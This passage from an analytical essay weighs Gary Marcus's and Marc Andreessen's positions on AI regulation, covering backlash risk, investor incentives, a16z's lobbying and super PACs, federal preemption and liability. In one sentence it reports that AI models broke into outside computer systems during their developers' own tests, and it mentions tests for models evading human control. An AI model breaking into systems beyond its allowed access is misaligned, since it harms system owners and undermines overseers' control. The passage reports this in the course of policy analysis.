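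Andreessen's argument also depends on how soon AI will help medicine. If Marcus is right that it will not help much for years, slowing it down would cause few deaths, but if he is wrong, each year of delay would cause more. Rapid progress increases the dangers of AI as well as the harm from delaying it, so it does not show which of them is right.

Marcus has a reply that does not depend on his forecasts. Answering the journalist Casey Newton, he wrote that if there was "even a 5% chance" he was wrong about AI slowing down, governments should prepare immediately, since a global treaty can take a decade. This is sound, but an accelerationist can use the same reasoning to argue that even a 5% chance of AI soon curing major diseases is a reason not to delay it. The cases differ because some disasters are permanent, while a late cure still helps everyone who comes after, though not the patients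 who died waiting for it.

### Whether recklessness will backfire

Marcus's warning that a reckless product could set AI back by a decade or more should worry accelerationists more than his other arguments, because it concerns how fast AI develops. If Andreessen counts the deaths from a one-year delay, he should also count those from a ten-year delay that careless companies cause.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety rule delays progress by 1 year and a backlash would delay it by 10. Let *p* be the chance of a backlash without the rule and *q* the chance with it. The expected delay is 10*p* years without the rule and 1 + 10*q* years with it, so the rule saves time if *p* − *q* > 0.1, meaning it cuts the chance of a backlash by more than 10 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 20% to 5% would reduce the expected delay from a backlash by 1.5 years, which is more than the 1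 year the rule adds. Cutting it from 8% to zero would reduce that delay by only 0.8 years, so the rule would slow progress overall.

The calculation leaves out the people the disaster itself would hurt, which makes the rule look worse than it is. It also leaves out that foreign competitors might not slow down and that rules tend to multiply, both of which would count against the rule. Above all, nobody knows *p* or *q*. Marcus offers no estimate, and an accelerationist who thinks a backlash is less than 10% likely can reject any rule that causes a year's delay, at least on grounds of time.

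Nuclear power, Marcus's historical example, supports him better abroad than in the United States. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs were rising, partly because of safety rules. The American history therefore partly supports Andreessen. But after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, although none of them had failed. A commission of the Japanese parliament called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the operator and its regulators. Weak oversight in Japan thus helped to end Germany's nuclear industry, and careful German operators could do little about it.

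Among AI companies, Cruise, the driverless car division of General Motors, comes closest to what Marcus describes. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. An unsafe product and a lack of candor caused this collapse, but the damage was mostly limited to Cruise, and Waymo kept its permits and grew. California's power to suspend one company may have helped prevent a reaction against all of them.

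In 2024 Marcus already saw signs of a wider backlash in protests against driverless cars in San Francisco and in a crowd at the SXSW festival that booed when ChatGPT's head of product spoke. The protests did not keep the cars away, and by mid-2026 Waymo's had driven more than 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area without a human driver. But protests and booing fall far short of the "massive mayhem" he has in mind, so they are weak evidence of how the public would react to a real disaster.

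## Investors' interests and the fight over AI regulation

Marcus suspects that accelerationists play down the dangers of AI because other people will bear the harm. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, he writes that accelerationism's "true goal seems to be simply to line the pockets" of AI investors and developers, "by shielding them from responsibility." Andreessen makes much the same accusation against big AI companies that ask for regulation.

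### Externalities and motives

Marcus bases his argument on externalities, the harms an activity causes to people who don't profit from it. His examples include kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices and misinformation that damages democracy.

Suppose a company can release a product now, earn $100 million and cause $60 million of damage to strangers. Six months of testing would reduce its earnings to $80 million and the damage to $10 million. Testing is better for society because it leaves a net gain of $70 million instead of $40 million. But a company that never pays for the damage earns $20 million more without the tests, so it skips them, even if everyone who works there is honest. If it had to pay for the damage, it would earn $30 million more by testing, so it would run the tests.

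Venture capitalists have a further reason to take risks, because they can lose only what they put into a company but share in all its gains. a16z answers in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* that its funds run for 10 to 20 years and that unsafe products would hurt it too. That gives the firm a reason to avoid a disaster big enough to ruin the AI market, but much less reason to prevent damage that costs its companies nothing.

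Andreessen could also reply that technology's largest externality is beneficial, because Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Economists usually take this as a reason to subsidize research, but it does not show that companies should be excused from compensating the people they harm.

The incentive Marcus describes is real, but it isn't enough to establish the movement's "true goal". Andreessen invests in AI, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, runs a company that designs AI chips, but many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles had no known stake in the industry. Andreessen was also praising technology in writing long before the AI boom. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, mentions essays from 2011 and 2020. These are only weak evidence of sincerity, because he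 was investing in software then too.

Even if the accelerationists were proven to have a selfish motive, they could still be right. A company that makes seat belts profits from a law that requires them, and seat belts still save lives. A motive matters when other people can't check a claim themselves. Investors who say that a rule would put startups out of business know more about startups' costs than legislators do, and they gain if legislators believe them, so legislators should ask for the cost figures.

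### Bootleggers and Little Tech

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen based his version of the accusation on the history of Prohibition. He divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules, as gangsters profited from the ban on alcohol. In a podcast that summer, he said that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody can enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He said that lawyers and lobbyists had helped to write it and that the same giant banks still dominated afterwards.

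Regulation can favor established companies because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. Google could easily afford a requirement that costs $5 million a year, but the same requirement would bankrupt a company with ten employees. An established company can therefore gain from a rule it dislikes if the rule hurts its competitors more. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call startups "Little Tech" and describe how successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them", by which they mean regulatory capture, where companies gain control of a regulator or the rules it writes. They name bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups and promise to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone.

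The theory also plausibly fit Sam Altman in 2023. His company then led the field, and that May he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Andreessen said that people usually fight attempts to regulate them, but that here "it's like the wolf is being invited into the henhouse".

But his argument has gaps. When Confino asked which big companies he meant, a16z declined to name any. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest. Meta was giving away AI models and stood to lose from the limits on open-source AI that he opposed. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, and a rule that applies only to big companies would give them little protection from smaller competitors. California's 2025 law on advanced AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

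### Whether a16z wants zero regulation

Marcus thinks accelerationists were trying to stretch the Overton window, the range of policies the public regards as acceptable. He says they made "the nonsensical idea of zero regulation" look workable by claiming that anything else would be too expensive for startups. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the claim that only trillion-dollar corporations can comply with regulations "sheer drivel." Russell pointed out that sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of them open every year.

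Russell's comparison disproves the claim that regulation as such kills small businesses, but it is weaker evidence about any particular AI rule. Inspectors have understood the hygiene rules for sandwich shops for decades. Nobody yet has a standard test for whether an AI model is safe, so an open-ended duty to prove safety could cost a startup a lot.

Neither Andreessen nor a16z has literally asked for zero regulation. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen relies on existing criminal law and accepts new bans on misuse. Perault (2025) wrote for a16z in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the question was "not whether AI should be regulated" but whether the law should govern how people build AI or how they use it. He compared AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers.

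a16z's roadmap from late 2025 is more detailed. It would bar children under 13 from AI services without parental consent and have a government office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. States could still punish harmful uses of AI and hear lawsuits over injuries. This is a substantive program, and allowing those lawsuits contradicts Marcus's claim that accelerationists want to escape all responsibility, although a16z published the roadmap more than a year after his book.

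However, the roadmap would require very little of the companies that develop AI. They would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and terms of service. No one could judge from these disclosures whether the model is safe. Perault's hammer comparison also fits the systems of 2026 poorly. AI models broke into outside computer systems during their developers' own tests, without any criminal using them. The harm came from development, the stage that a16z wants to regulate least.

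The firm's lobbying came closer to what Marcus described than its published proposals did. In 2024 it campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes and would have let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Fortune reported that a16z and OpenAI both supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulations in 2025. The House had put the ban into a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the ban would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing." That would have left close to zero regulation of AI as such, though general laws against fraud and discrimination would have remained.

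### The OpenAI board crisis

Marcus and Andreessen drew opposite lessons from events at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, whose board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who had fired him had left.

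Marcus wrote that weekend that he felt "sick to his stomach". *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) quotes posts in which he pointed out that a board "with no financial interest was supposed to look out for humanity", and that people with a financial interest were about to defeat it. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and, as Lichtenberg reported, shared a thread telling "Doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance on a "ridiculous stunt".

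Andreessen's reading has held up less well than Marcus's. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but if the finding is right, Andreessen mistook a quarrel over trust for an attack by doomers. Marcus's reading does not depend on why the board fired Altman, since it concerns what happened next. In his book, Marcus went further and inferred that the employees wanted to save a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale gave them a strong reason to want Altman back, but so did loyalty and the fear that their employer would collapse.

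David Sacks, then a private investor, openly called for "founders and investors who have skin in the game" to replace OpenAI's board. People with money at stake have good reason to keep a company from failing, but much less reason to protect strangers, which was the purpose of this unusual board.

### Leading the Future and the midterms

After the Senate vote, a16z and its allies turned to elections. In August 2025 they launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national standard for AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Andreessen was now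 funding the same campaign as Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the company that had looked most like a bootlegger in 2023.

Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that a16z had also funded and that helped unseat critics of cryptocurrency in 2024. Such groups do not need to persuade voters about their own issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called a candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI.

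Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake's methods work only on subjects that voters ignore, and that voters had begun to care about AI. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). A lawyer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous.

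The AI super PACs then largely avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest such effort, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had backed losers. Republicans did badly across the country, so these defeats do not prove that AI money hurt any candidate. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics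 was clearly not working.

The other side had corporate money too. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026 because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gifts on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Andreessen's theory predicts that a leading AI company would pay for a campaign for stricter rules, but one would also expect this from a company that believes its own warnings.

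Andreessen's funding of Leading the Future also doesn't establish whether he was acting on the manifesto's beliefs or protecting his investments, since either motive could explain it. His spending could separate the two only if they conflicted, for example if a16z campaigned for a policy that sped up AI but lost the firm money. There is no clear case of that in this record. But the investors with the most to gain did put large sums behind weaker rules, which is a good reason to check their claims, as well as Anthropic's.

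### Where preemption stands

The two networks disagree most about preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law or order on the same subject. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that both accept some safeguards, including protections for children. There are respectable reasons for preemption. In a review of earlier technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress had generally preempted state laws to spare national industries from conflicting rules, stop one state from governing the others, or use federal expertise. Each of these reasons could apply to AI, and none requires weak federal rules.

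Since the ban failed in 2025, supporters of preemption have relied mainly on the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. By then, legal action by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had already led Colorado to replace its AI law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled.

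Congress has not passed a preemption law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a bill that overrides strict state laws now looks much less likely to pass than it did when Leading the Future began.

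### Liability and regulation

In September 2026, the debate turned to liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm after it has happened. Lonsdale had argued for liability instead of regulation, and Sacks had shared his argument. Marcus replied that he agreed AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but he wanted regulation as well. "Regulation and liability are not mutually exclusive," he wrote on X. "In aviation, we have both."

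Lonsdale's proposal would deal directly with the externality, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It would also let the company find the cheapest way to do so, which helps when regulators know less about the technology than developers do. Marcus goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation, since courts have applied general negligence law to new machines for more than a century.

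But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A startup worth $50 million that causes $5 billion of damage can compensate its victims for at most 1% of their losses before it goes bankrupt. Liability therefore has the least effect on startups, the companies that a16z most wants to spare from regulation. A law could require them to buy insurance, but that would itself be a regulation. Victims must also find out who harmed them and prove it, which is hard when a fraudster is anonymous or a virus's origin is unknown.

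Marcus had already argued about this with Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, when he testified in May 2023, and he reprints the exchange in his post. Hawley doubted that a new AI agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." He suggested letting anyone harmed by AI sue, including people who had received false medical or election information. Marcus answered that this would make a lot of lawyers rich but would be too slow, since a lawsuit can take a decade or more. He added that existing law had gaps, for example on copyright and mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked whether lawsuits were really slower than Congress, and said that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself.

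Hawley had a point about threats of legal action, which work long before a case reaches a verdict. Marcus did not answer the objection about regulatory capture in this exchange, but elsewhere in the hearing he warned against rules so burdensome that they keep out small companies. Andreessen makes the same complaint.

Aviation offers a better answer than the one he gave. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulation had failed in the way Hawley feared, but the victims' families could still sue, and Boeing paid them compensation. Courts can punish a company that has captured its regulator, but lawsuits are too slow to prevent the next crash, so a regulator is still needed to ground the plane. Andreessen could point out that Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large passenger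 jets, and that the cost of certification helps keep competitors out. But no other form of transport matches the airlines' safety record, and few passengers would accept less safety in exchange for a third manufacturer.

Hawley has put forward a bipartisan plan for regulating AI, and on the day of Marcus's post he wrote on X that AI companies should be liable for "whatever bad stuff their bots do".
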